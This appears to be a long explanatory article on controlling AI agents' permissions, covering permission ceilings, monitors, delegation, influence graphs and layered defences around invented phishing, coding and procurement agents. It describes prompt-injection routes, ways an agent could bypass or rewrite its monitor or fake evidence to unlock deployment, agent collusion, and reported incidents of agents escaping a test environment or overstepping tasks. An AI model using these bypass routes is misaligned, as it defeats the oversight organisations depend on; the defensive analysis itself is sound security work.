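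To calculate the agent's permissions, the software first selects the evidence that is valid and applies to current conditions. It then works out which claims that evidence supports, such as "this model removes phishing messages reliably". A policy written by the organisation turns the supported claims into permissions, which can never exceed a permission ceiling that only the person or body granting them can change. If a claim loses its support, the policy may lower a limit, require approval or remove an action. New evidence can restore what the agent lost.

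Shajari tested a prototype on a simulated trading agent. The agent could initially place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own, under a ceiling of $30,000. Shajari then changed the market conditions to ones the agent's evaluation had not covered, but kept the agent's model, tools and credentials the same. The prototype removed live trading, cut the order limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier permissions. In another test, Shajari replaced the agent's model, and the prototype again narrowed the agent's permissions.

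The permissions still depended heavily on the organisation's policy. Given the same evidence and market change, a cautious policy produced the $1,000 limit with no live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. To check for needless restrictions, Shajari also changed a dashboard's colour theme, and the permissions stayed the same.

Permissions can also shrink while approved work is waiting. An analyst might approve 500 removals just before the company cuts the phishing agent's limit to 50. Shajari's prototype numbers each version of an agent's permissions and attaches the current number to every approval. In the test, it rejected an order approved under version 1 because version 2 had taken effect, and the order never reached the simulated broker. Shajari cautions that an outside service that has already accepted an action may be unable to undo it.

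These tests show that software can follow such rules in one simulated setting. In the market test, Shajari had specified in advance that the evaluation depended on normal market conditions. If a company did not record the language of its phishing trial, its agent would keep the same permissions when German email arrived. Shajari also calls detecting unknown changes an open research problem. None of the reported scenarios covered evidence that expired on a set date or permissions that widened in stages, so the prototype is little help in deciding when to promote an agent.

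### Testing the controls

The agent's clean record is not evidence that the company could recover if the agent wrongly removed an email. The help desk may never have restored a message, and perhaps nobody has tried to cut off the agent's access while it was working. The head of email security can test both controls without waiting for the agent to make a mistake.

To test recovery, staff could plant harmless messages in several mailboxes, have the agent remove them and ask the help desk to restore them. They would check that each message came back to the right folder with its attachments, and record how long the restoration took. They should repeat the test with messages that have been in quarantine for almost 30 days. To test revocation, an administrator could withdraw the agent's credential while removals are queued, then count how many still go through.

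The approval step needs testing as well. AWS's graduated-autonomy system mixes artificial cases with known correct answers into an agent's normal work to see whether the agent handles them properly. A company could test its analysts in a similar way by adding proposals to remove obviously genuine messages and counting how many the analysts reject. If they approve most of them, the agent's high acceptance rate is weak evidence for widening its permissions.

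AWS also records the state before each action so that operators can reverse mistakes, and provides an emergency stop that it says typically takes effect within seconds. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for a manual kill switch that works in less than one second and for the ability to undo actions where possible, but its published promotion requirements don't include testing either one. An organisation could therefore promote an agent with an excellent record and discover during the agent's first serious incident that the kill switch doesn't work.

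Tests of outside controls remain informative in some situations where the 3/*n* calculation no longer holds. An email server that rejects a revoked credential will do so regardless of what an attacker writes in a message or which model the agent uses. But a new email system or a shorter quarantine period would require new tests, and an attacker who gained an administrator's account might disable the controls.

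With tested controls, the company can estimate the worst case without knowing the agent's error rate. Suppose the email system limits the agent to 100 removals an hour, and drills show that staff can detect a problem and revoke access within two hours. An agent under an attacker's control could remove about 200 messages before it lost access. If the restoration tests succeeded, the help desk could recover those messages, although some might come back after a deadline had passed. That would be a reasonable basis for moving deletion from supervised to conditional, provided the agent's routine errors had also been manageable so far.

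The same drills would not justify letting the agent send email unsupervised. The help desk can restore a deleted contract from quarantine, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent forwards a contract to a stranger.

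## A limit that good performance cannot raise

A company may decide that its phishing agent should never forward email to outsiders, however good the agent's record becomes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) formally models such a limit. In the model, an agent's permissions can grow with evidence, but only up to a ceiling that no evidence can raise. The model also deals with agents that change after being authorised, which a ceiling alone can't do.

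### A coding agent under a grant

In the model, a person authorises an agent by issuing a grant, which fixes three things. The permission ceiling, *B*, is the set of all effects the agent could ever be allowed to have under that grant. The initial permissions are a subset of *B*. The transition envelope, as Zhang and Zhang call it, lists the changes to the agent or its situation after which the grant remains valid. A monitor, a program outside the agent, stores the grant and checks each action before it takes effect.

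Suppose a developer gives a coding agent several weeks to repair an unreliable program. The ceiling contains edit, test and push (sending changed code to the company's shared repository), but not deploy (putting the new code into use by customers). The agent starts with edit and test. In practice, each entry would also name the files or the part of the repository it covers.

Whenever someone or something proposes new permissions for the agent, the monitor applies one rule:

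active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ *B*

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that appear in both sets. The monitor accepts a proposal to narrow permissions, such as dropping editing for a while, without requiring evidence. Widening requires whatever evidence the grant specifies, such as a certain number of successful repairs. Exchanging one permission for another also requires evidence, because the agent would gain a permission it did not have.

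After a good record, the agent proposes edit, test, push and deploy. The monitor confirms that the record meets the grant's conditions and calculates:

{edit, test, push, deploy} ∩ {edit, test, push} = {edit, test, push}

The agent gains permission to push but not to deploy, and a record ten times as long would not change that. To allow deployment, the developer would have to issue a new grant with a higher ceiling.

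Zhang and Zhang reject the alternative of letting permissions follow whatever the task needs at the moment, because the estimate of that need comes from the agent's own plan. If an attacker altered the plan through prompt injection, the system would grant permissions at the attacker's request.

The developer still has to choose the ceiling *B*, which gives little protection if it is high and interrupts useful work if it is low. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for setting it.

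### Changes that suspend the grant

Suppose in the third week the company switches the coding agent to a model from another provider. The agent's permissions are still edit, test and push, all inside *B*. But the developer's list covered only small changes, such as updates to the agent's notes, so the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action. The ceiling alone would not have stopped the agent, because the new model has no permissions that the old one lacked, though it might use them much more carelessly. Shajari's prototype narrowed an agent's permissions after a change of model, whereas here the agent loses them all until the developer issues a new grant.

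Zhang and Zhang describe six overlapping kinds of change that can make a grant outdated. The table applies them to the coding agent.

| What changes | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The company switches to another model | Evaluate the agent again, and continue only if the list allows the change |
| Tools and access | The agent gains a network connection | Work out again what it can reach |
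| Delegation | The agent starts a helper agent | Give the helper only what its part of the job needs |
| Phase of the task | Work moves from testing to pushing | Require a separate check at that point |
| Trusted content | A line from a web page becomes a saved rule | Record where it came from, and review before serious actions |
| Enforcement | Someone weakens the sandbox | Stop until a person with higher authority approves the update |

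A change of phase is easy to miss because the agent stays the same. An agent may need no new tool to move from testing to pushing, so a monitor that only compared tool lists would not detect the change, even though a push affects everyone who uses the repository.

It is hard to decide how much an agent may change before its grant is suspended. If any change suspended the grant, the coding agent would stop each time it saved a note. If the list of permitted changes were too broad, those changes could add up to something the developer never intended. In one example from Zhang and Zhang, an agent adds a permitted software package and then makes a permitted configuration edit, and the two together open a network connection. They consider this the main open problem in their model. A careful monitor would need to work out everything the agent could do before each action, but no program can do that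 exactly for an agent that may run arbitrary commands. The monitor therefore has to overestimate, and will sometimes suspend an agent that has done nothing dangerous. It may also miss some changes entirely, since a provider can alter a model without telling its customers.

### The theorem and its four assumptions

Zhang and Zhang prove what they call a non-amplification theorem. However much an agent changes, every protected effect it has will lie within at least one ceiling that a user issued. Protected effects are those the monitor is supposed to control. For a single action, the proof is a chain of three steps, in which ⊆ means "lies within":

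actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ *B*

The first step holds because the monitor's account of a request covers everything the action will do. The second holds because the monitor allows only requests within the active permissions. The third follows from the intersection rule, since intersecting any set with *B* leaves nothing outside *B*. If every protected effect passes through the monitor, the chain applies to everything the agent does.

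The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work. There are four, and each could fail for the coding agent:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor. The agent might find a cloud password in a settings file and use it to deploy the code directly, without sending the monitor a request.
2. The request covers everything the action does. If the company's build server automatically deploys whatever reaches the main version of the code, permission to push is also permission to deploy.
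3. All active and delegated permissions lie within a ceiling that a user issued. The agent might start a helper that runs under the developer's own login and can therefore open the customer database.
4. The agent can't control the monitor. If the company keeps the permission rules in the same repository as the code, an agent that may edit the repository can rewrite its own ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the monitor follows its rules correctly and the guarantee still fails. The software around a coding agent loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs an ordinary test whose output goes to an outside server. The monitor's record of the agent's tools is out of date, so the monitor approves the action as a local test, and it will do so every time the action is repeated.

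A company can check some of these assumptions before it relies on the theorem. It can search the agent's files for passwords, trace what happens automatically after a push, and see which login a helper agent receives. But the theorem no longer applies if any one assumption fails, so a company with no defences besides the monitor has a single point of failure.

### Evidence the agent can produce itself

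Suppose the developer had included deploy in the ceiling, with conditions. One hundred passing tests would unlock push, and 20 pushes without a reported fault would unlock deploy. On the first day the agent can only edit and test, but the worst case already includes deployment, because an agent under an attacker's control could edit the tests until they passed, make 20 trivial pushes and then deploy whatever the attacker wanted.

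Zhang and Zhang turn this reasoning into a general calculation. It starts with the agent's initial permissions and finds what evidence the agent could produce with them. It then adds any permissions that evidence would unlock, and repeats until there is nothing more to add. The result is an upper bound on what the agent can reach. If the agent can produce all the required evidence itself, that bound equals the ceiling, and the conditions have not tightened the security guarantee.

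Such conditions are still useful because an agent that makes mistakes but is not under attack probably won't fake its test results. Withholding push access until the tests pass therefore reduces the harm from ordinary errors. Zhang and Zhang accordingly treat evidence as a way to improve reliability and the ceiling as the protection against attackers. A clean record can be good enough to decide which permissions below the ceiling are active, even though an attacker could fake it.

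To get a tighter guarantee, the developer has to require something the agent can't produce. If push also needed a reviewer's signature, the calculation would stop at edit and test until somebody signed, so the agent could not begin the 20 pushes that lead to deployment. Zhang and Zhang also suggest requiring tests by an independent evaluator or waiting until a set date. Waiting would delay an attacker but provide no evidence about the agent, and a signature given without thought would be little better. Zhang and Zhang leave open how independent such checks are in practice.

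This affects schemes that promote agents from level to level. Zhang and Zhang argue that if good performance alone can take an agent to the top level, the scheme's security guarantee is that of the top level from the start. They cite the Agentic Trust Framework as a scheme that expands autonomy after good performance, but it is not a clear example of the problem because named people must approve every promotion. AWS's graduated-autonomy system, which promotes agents automatically based on their scores, is a clearer example unless the company separately limits what the highest tier may do.

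Permissions also tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because the agent keeps the evidence it has already earned. Zhang and Zhang recommend removing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This limits the accidental damage the agent could do at a given moment, but it doesn't change the worst case, because the agent can earn the permission back the same way.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

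The theorem covers each effect separately. Suppose the coding agent's ceiling includes reading a secret key, which some tests need, and posting comments on a public list of known bugs. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in a bug report to read the key and post it as a comment, the key becomes public, but the theorem still holds because both actions lie within the ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this gap. Closing it requires information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where the labelled data can go. A cruder precaution is to withdraw the agent's permission to post as soon as it reads the key, which the model allows because permissions can be narrowed freely. The restriction would have to last as long as the key might remain in the agent's memory or notes. For an agent that works for months, that could be most of that time.

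The problem is harder to notice when the two permissions belong to different agents, because neither agent's list of permissions looks dangerous. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes that a company limit what an agent can reach through other agents as well as what it can do directly. In the method's influence graph, each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another that it could influence. An arrow requires either that the first agent can write to something the second reads or that the two can exchange messages. Parisel assumes that messages allow influence in both directions, since a reply can carry a hidden instruction.

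An arrow also has to matter enough to be worth reviewing. To measure this, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments and teams below it. The distance between two resources is:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*F* is a sensitivity score between 1 and 2. *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at 0, so resources in different departments are further apart than resources in the same team. The company chooses a threshold, and an arrow appears only if the largest distance between the two agents' relevant permissions reaches it.

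One part of Parisel's worked example has two agents in an invented company. A payments agent in Finance can write wire-transfer records and place approvals in a signing queue. A release agent in Engineering reads that queue and can also read the release manifest, a record for a new version of the company's software. The graph for this pair has one arrow:

payments agent → release agent (through the signing queue)

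Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is one level below the top, so *D* is 1. With a sensitivity score of 1.75, the distance between the wire-transfer records and the release manifest is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. That equals the threshold in the example, so the arrow counts.

The payments agent's own permissions are all in Finance, but through the arrow its "effective autonomy" also includes everything the release agent may do. In this company, an approval in the signing queue can also open the release manifest, so the payments agent can both influence the release agent and authorise its access. Parisel classes this combination as collusion, even if neither agent intends harm. Reviewing the agents one at a time would probably miss it, since each stays within the example's limit for a single agent.

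A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has authorised every arrow, and the graph contains no collusion. Besides the pattern in the example, collusion includes an agent influencing whoever approves its requests, and influence that connects areas the company requires to stay apart. The rule about separate areas could catch a version of the leaked key case split between two agents. One agent might read customer records and write summaries to a shared folder, while another reads the folder and emails suppliers. The rule would catch this only if the company had already listed customer data and outgoing email as areas to separate, and if the arrow reached the threshold.

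Because Parisel emphasizes distance, the graph can miss dangerous combinations that are close together. Suppose one agent prepares payments and another approves them, and all their permissions lie within the Treasury team. Any two of their resources would be at most 2 × 1/128, or about 0.016, apart, so no arrow would appear at the example's threshold. Yet fraud is an obvious risk if one corrupted agent prepares a payment and another approves it. Parisel leaves such local cases to ordinary access controls. A lower threshold would include them but give the security team many more arrows to review.

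### Smaller permissions at each hand-over

Agents can also create new combinations while they work, by passing parts of a job to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), recommends that permissions shrink at every hand-over, with the delegating agent passing on only those needed for that part of the job. In Zhang and Zhang's exact version of this requirement, a helper's permissions must lie within both the first agent's permissions and those for the smaller task.

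Suppose the coding agent, which may edit, test and push code, asks a helper to check whether a repair works. The helper receives permission only to run tests. If it passes work to a third agent, that agent can receive the same permission or a narrower one, such as permission to run a single test. A hidden instruction could persuade the helper to ask for permission to push, but the helper has no such permission to use or pass on.

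One way to build this is with tokens that carry their own restrictions. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, a token lets an agent read the files in one project's folder and do nothing else in the file store. Each agent in the chain can add restrictions before passing the token on. Tomašev and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to do this and gives a caller full use of a tool. They would also limit which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that can use a tool well may be a poor judge of who else should have it. If an agent behaved suspiciously, the system would cancel its tokens and those of every agent further down the chain.

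Shrinking permissions prevents a helper from gaining more permissions than the agent that created it, but it doesn't prevent harmful combinations. The coding agent could ask one helper to read the secret key and another to post a comment, and each would hold fewer permissions than the coding agent itself. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an attacker can divide a harmful job into parts that look harmless, so that its purpose appears only when someone combines the results. Parisel's graph might reveal the connection, but it is drawn from permissions the company has already assigned, so the company would have to add each new helper and rerun the analysis before the helper began work.

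### Adjustable limits and permanent ones

AWS lists "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation" among the controls for agents in Scope 4, the highest level of its 2025 matrix. But in its 2026 principles, AWS expects some boundaries to stay permanent for the foreseeable future, whatever the agent's record. These recommendations are compatible if the self-adjusting boundaries are the active permissions and the permanent ones form the ceiling. AWS's reference page for the matrix also limits Scope 4 agents to their designed purpose, though a company would have to translate that purpose into specific permissions before a monitor could enforce it as *B*.

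Scope 4 agents also particularly need a list of permitted changes. AWS lists a capability for "recursive self-improvement and capability expansion" among their characteristics and warns companies to prevent unauthorised expansion, but it does not specify which changes should end an agent's existing authorisation.

A permanent limit in AWS's sense is stronger than Zhang and Zhang's ceiling, which lasts only as long as the grant. A manager impressed by the coding agent's record can issue a new grant that includes deployment. The theorem guarantees that a person will make that decision, but the person may give the record too much weight. A company could guard against this by raising a ceiling only when the consequences of an action have changed. For example, it might allow the agent to deploy once engineers have shown they can reverse a bad deployment within minutes. It would have no similar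 reason to let an agent publish customer data, since no improvement in the agent or its controls would make the data private again.

Neither theory has been tested on a running system. Zhang and Zhang propose a test in which researchers would repeat the same tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways, and record how often old grants survived, the agent's effects went beyond what the user had allowed, harmless changes caused a suspension, and users had to reauthorise the agent. Parisel invented the ten agents in the worked example, and leaves the choice of thresholds and the accuracy of the warnings to future work. The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues is also untested. The rate of needless suspensions may matter most to whether anyone uses a transition list. If harmless changes stopped an agent several times a day, developers would probably start writing lists that permit every change.

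## A compromised procurement agent and four layers of defence

Zhang and Zhang's theorem no longer protects a company once an agent can bypass the monitor, so the company also needs defence in depth. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 30 April.

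The agencies illustrate the danger of broad permissions with an invented example. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses and, through it, gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

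The agencies don't say what the tool does or how much the organisation loses. Suppose it looks up delivery dates on a courier's website. An attacker who controls the tool has two ways to get at the organisation's money. The tool can return a hidden instruction along with the delivery date, and the agent may follow it. Or, if the tool runs with the agent's credentials, its code can call the finance system without involving the model.

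### The attack with controls in place

The agencies recommend overlapping layers of controls but do not specify how many. Brown and Saner's four layers (network, application, agent and data) are a convenient way to go back through the attack.

Network controls decide which systems can communicate. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice to deny agents network access by default and allow only the connections they need, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The delivery tool could then contact only the courier's website, so it couldn't send contracts to the attacker's server or call the finance system. Segmentation, which divides a network into zones with controlled crossings, would also keep the attacker away from other agents. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a scheduling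 component in a customer-support system and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because little separates them. But the procurement agent needs access to the finance system. If it follows a hidden instruction to pay the attacker, the request goes to the same address as a genuine payment, so network controls wouldn't block it.

At the application layer, the finance system can cap payments and check the agent's authorisation at every request. The organisation in the example checked permissions only at deployment. The agencies warn that attackers can exploit an old authorisation, and they want a new decision for each request. These controls would stop a payment above the cap, or one made under a permission the company had since withdrawn. They would miss a $4,000 payment to an approved supplier whose bank details the attacker had changed. This is the confused deputy problem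 again, because the agent is allowed to approve payments and would pass a check of that permission alone.

One remedy is to check the authority of the person behind the request. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend this, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). If an employee can't open a record through the normal application, an agent working for that employee shouldn't be able to either. The procurement agent often has no particular employee behind it, so a company could instead pay an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery that other people recorded, as many accounts departments already do.

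At the agent layer, the company controls the agent's tools, surroundings and identity. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions. Such a list would block a tampered version of the delivery tool, but not a change on the supplier's server that kept the same version number. Isolating the tool from the agent's credentials would prevent the direct call to the finance system, but not the hidden instruction. Giving the agent a separate identity would let the company cut it off without locking out employees, but wouldn't distinguish the agent's own decisions from the attacker's.

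The company could also divide the agent's work. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against giving any one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The procurement agent has all three. The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so one agent might read the courier's replies while another approves payments. A hidden instruction in a reply would then reach an agent that can't pay anyone. The protection depends on what the reader may send to the other agent. Free text could include the hidden instruction, whereas a date alone would give the attacker little influence.

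Data controls restrict access to records, protect logs and keep backups. If the agent could open only the contract for the current purchase, the attacker couldn't alter the others. The agencies recommend protecting logs by denying agents permission to write to them. In one of their examples, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

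A protected log can still fail to show that anything is wrong, because it would accurately record that the procurement agent approved a payment. Somebody has to compare it with a record the agent can't influence, such as the bank statement. If the delivery tool belongs to an outside company, that company's own records are not enough either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) recommend that organisations keep their own logs of what service providers do on their systems, in a form the providers can't change or delete. The recommendation concerns service providers in general, but it would cover a supplier whose tool logs in to the company's systems.

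Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter, in storage the agent can't access with its credentials. These would restore a changed contract, but not money that had left the bank. An action can also be hard to undo when it affects someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had manipulated a gym's booking system to get its user into classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change.

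### How much the attacker can take

Even with all these controls, small payments to an altered bank account could get through. A payment cap limits the damage. Suppose the finance system lets the agent approve at most $20,000 a day, and the company always detects a fraud and stops the agent within two days. The most the attacker can take is:

$20,000 per day × 2 days = $40,000

As with the phishing agent's hourly limit, the company doesn't need to know the agent's error rate, but it must decide what counts as a day. If the cap resets at midnight, an attacker with access from Monday afternoon to Wednesday afternoon can use three days' allowances and take $60,000. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period reduces the maximum loss to $40,000.

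Cutting the detection time from two days to two hours would only halve the loss, to $20,000, because the attacker can spend a whole day's allowance in the first second. To benefit fully from faster detection, the company would also need a spending cap over a shorter period. With a limit of $2,500 in any hour and detection within two hours, the attacker could take at most $5,000. Rittenhouse and Johnson propose measuring "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness remains exploitable before controls contain it. They also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.

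The two days are the least certain part of the calculation. In October 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, reported that AI agents had accessed Indian organisations' systems without authorisation. The organisations had not detected this themselves, according to Financial Express' *CERT-In alert raises focus on agentic AI guardrails*. Detection is likely to be weakest when an agent is new. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect anomalies. If a fraud went unnoticed for those 30 days, the limit would be $600,000.

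A company can avoid relying on detection by giving the agent an allowance that doesn't refill automatically. The agent might have $30,000 to spend until an employee has compared its payments with the bank statement and confirmed the account details with the suppliers. The attacker could then take no more than $30,000 between checks, even if nobody suspected anything. However, the agent stops work whenever the allowance runs out, and an employee who renews it without doing these checks gives the attacker another $30,000.

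A cap also covers only the payments that the agent itself approves. If the attacker changes the bank details in a $300,000 contract, an employee may pay the next genuine invoice into the attacker's account. The company needs a separate control for this, such as phoning the supplier before accepting new details. At a US government technology event covered by MeriTalk (2026), Dan Carroll of Dell Federal recommended calling back on a known number for requests that involve sensitive data or access. Caps for separate agents also add up. If one attack reached ten agents, each with the same $20,000 cap, it could cost $400,000 in two days.

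### How often an attack succeeds

The cap limits the cost of a successful attack, and the layers are supposed to make success rare. Suppose each of the four layers stops 90% of attempts. Suppose also that they fail independently, so that an attempt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The proportion that gets past all four is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

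The 90% figure is an illustration. The agencies give no success rates for any layer. Researchers have, however, begun to measure how often rules on tool permissions stop hidden instructions.

Now suppose that 1% of attempts use a stolen credential that opens all four layers. Those attempts all succeed, and the other 99% face the same odds as before:

(0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%

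That is about 100 times as many successful attempts, and nearly all of them use the shared credential. Improving each layer to stop 99% of ordinary attempts instead of 90% would hardly help, because about 1% of all attempts would still get through. Adding a fifth layer that accepted the same credential would hardly help either. Ensuring that no single credential opens every layer would reduce successful attempts by a factor of about 100.

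Even odds of 1 in 10,000 are poor protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The table shows how the number of attempts needed to reach 63% falls as a larger share of them use the shared credential.

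| Attempts using the shared credential | Attempts that get through | Attempts for a 63% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 900 | About 900 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | About 100 |

Real attempts are rarely independent. A layer that blocks a request once will probably block it again, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can improve the next attempt. The company can also learn from refusals. If it suspended the agent after 20 refused requests, an attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would have only about a 0.2% chance of success overall. If 1% of attempts used the shared credential, the overall chance would be about 18%.

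The multiplication also assumes that every layer has some chance of stopping the attack. The network layer doesn't stop the $4,000 payment to an altered bank account, because the finance system is a permitted destination. The data layer may help investigators later, but it doesn't stop the payment either. If only the other two layers can block the payment, and each stops 90% of attempts, 1 in 100 will succeed even without a shared credential. A company therefore has to count its layers separately for each kind of harm.

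### What can open every layer

Shared credentials are the most obvious single point of failure. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. If the procurement agent's cloud key also gives access to the firewall settings, the logs and the backups, the layers may all fail together. The NCSC therefore includes in an agent's blast radius every key, authenticated session and grant of access to another service that the agent can use. CERT-In's advisory listed weaknesses including payment keys stored as plain text and cloud roles with excessive permissions.

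To limit this damage, a company can give each agent its own credentials and put the backups under a different administrator's account. The NCSC also recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, according to DIGIT. That makes a stolen credential useless sooner, but one that gives access to everything for an hour is still dangerous, because an agent may need only seconds to misuse it.

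The identity service, which confirms who is making each request, is a less visible weakness. Even if every agent has its own credential, all four layers may rely on this one service to recognise it. An attacker who can create identities there can pass as an authorised agent at every layer. The agencies recommend keeping a trusted register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any that are not on it. This would expose an unregistered agent, but not one added by an attacker who can edit the register.

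If the identity service goes down, the other systems have to either refuse all requests, which stops every agent, or allow them, which means an attacker can get requests approved by taking the service offline. The agencies prefer systems to fail safe, with agents stopping and passing uncertain cases to people. This is better for the procurement agent because the company can usually recover from a late payment more easily than from a fraudulent one.

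A mistake in one configuration file can also undo all four layers without any attacker. Suppose a single file holds the permitted destinations, the payment cap, the tool list and the log settings. An engineer who replaces it with an old test version could remove every limit at once. The company could divide the file, so that the finance department approves changes to the cap and the network team approves changes to destinations. It could also test the limits after every change, for instance by submitting a $20,001 payment for approval and checking that the finance system rejects it. Regular checks matter more with agents than with ordinary software because, as the NCSC warns, an agent may discover weaknesses in the configuration of its own controls.

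Controls that use AI can share a weakness too. The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. If both agents use the same model, a hidden instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other. Until tests show that the two agents make different mistakes, the company shouldn't treat the second agent as an independent layer.

### One gateway or several checks

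AWS wants every interaction between an agent and the outside world to pass through its "security box". Its AgentCore Gateway sits between agents and their tools, checks the agent's identity and permissions at each call, and can inspect details such as the amount of a payment. AWS argues that managing access separately for each agent and tool soon becomes unworkable. A company with 20 agents and 30 tools has 600 possible pairs. With a gateway, the company still has to decide which agent may use which tool, but it can write all the rules in one place and connect each agent and tool only once.

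Rittenhouse and Johnson consider refusing every tool call by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents. A gateway with a $20,000 cap would refuse a $50,000 payment even if a hidden instruction had led the procurement agent to attempt it.

The gateway wouldn't stop the delivery tool's own code from calling the finance system directly with the agent's credential, because that call doesn't pass through the gateway. The company could close this route by making the finance system accept agents' requests only from the gateway. But then an attacker who took over the gateway could approve payments as any agent, a gateway failure would stop every agent, and a wrong rule would apply to all of them. AWS offers formally verified enforcement, which uses mathematical methods to check the software that applies the rules, but this can't reveal that somebody typed $200,000 in a rule when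 they meant $20,000.

Checking again at each resource reduces this dependence. If the finance system enforces its own $20,000 cap, it will refuse a larger payment even when the gateway has approved it. If the gateway stops 99% of fraudulent payments and the finance system independently stops 90% of the rest, only 1 in 1,000 gets through. But if the finance system copies its cap from the gateway's rules, one error defeats both checks. At the event that MeriTalk covered, Judson Walker of the network company Versa Networks recommended writing policy centrally and enforcing it close to the systems being protected. This would catch a request that bypassed the gateway, but a mistake in the central policy would spread to every system.

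Separate rules take more work. The two caps can end up at different values, and an employee who raises one may not understand why payments still fail. Some older systems may have no cap to set. The extra check is worth this trouble for payments, changes to bank details and deletion of backups, where a mistake is expensive or hard to reverse. The gateway alone is enough for looking up a delivery date.

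### Low-risk tasks, and what comes after them

If the organisation had followed the agencies' advice, it would not have deployed this agent. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering other solutions, including eliminating low-value processes instead of automating them. For example, it is safer to abolish a purchase approval that nobody needs than to give the task to an agent.

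The agencies recommend progressive autonomy for suitable tasks, including a return to narrower access after failures. The procurement agent might begin by comparing suppliers' quotes and later draft purchase orders for an employee to send. According to the NCSC's summary of the guidance, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an organisation that can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions isn't ready to deploy it.

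The agencies are less clear about whether an agent may ever progress to sensitive work. They say an agent approved for low-risk tasks must not move on to riskier ones by itself. But they also describe safeguards under which several agents would have to agree to a "high stakes" action and a person would have to approve it. In their conclusion, they advise caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and accessed the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described lower-risk uses as the place to start before expanding. In November, its *Securing AI testing environments* still referred readers to the earlier guidance for deploying and operating agents. The low-risk rule therefore looks like a starting point, but the agencies haven't said what evidence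 would justify going beyond it.

AWS is more optimistic. Ryland and his colleagues write that even a conservative analysis will find that the benefits of agents "clearly outweigh the risks in many domains". They cite rapid adoption by businesses and governments as confirmation. Adoption shows that organisations expect to benefit, but not that they have measured their losses, and AWS profits when they adopt agents. The agencies don't give figures for losses or benefits either, and their job gives them more reason to worry about breaches than about lost productivity.

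The two positions overlap, since AWS's "many domains" could consist largely of low-risk tasks. AWS also wants a person to make the final decision on financial transactions at first. Both AWS and the agencies would extend existing security practice to agents instead of replacing it. So would most of the organisations that responded when NIST, the US standards body, asked for advice on securing agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). After an agent has made a long run of good decisions on one type of payment, AWS would let it make those payments without prior approval, but the agencies would still want a person to approve any high-impact action first.

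Staffing will affect which approach organisations can follow. At the October event, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict the privileges of AI agents and monitor the agents continuously.

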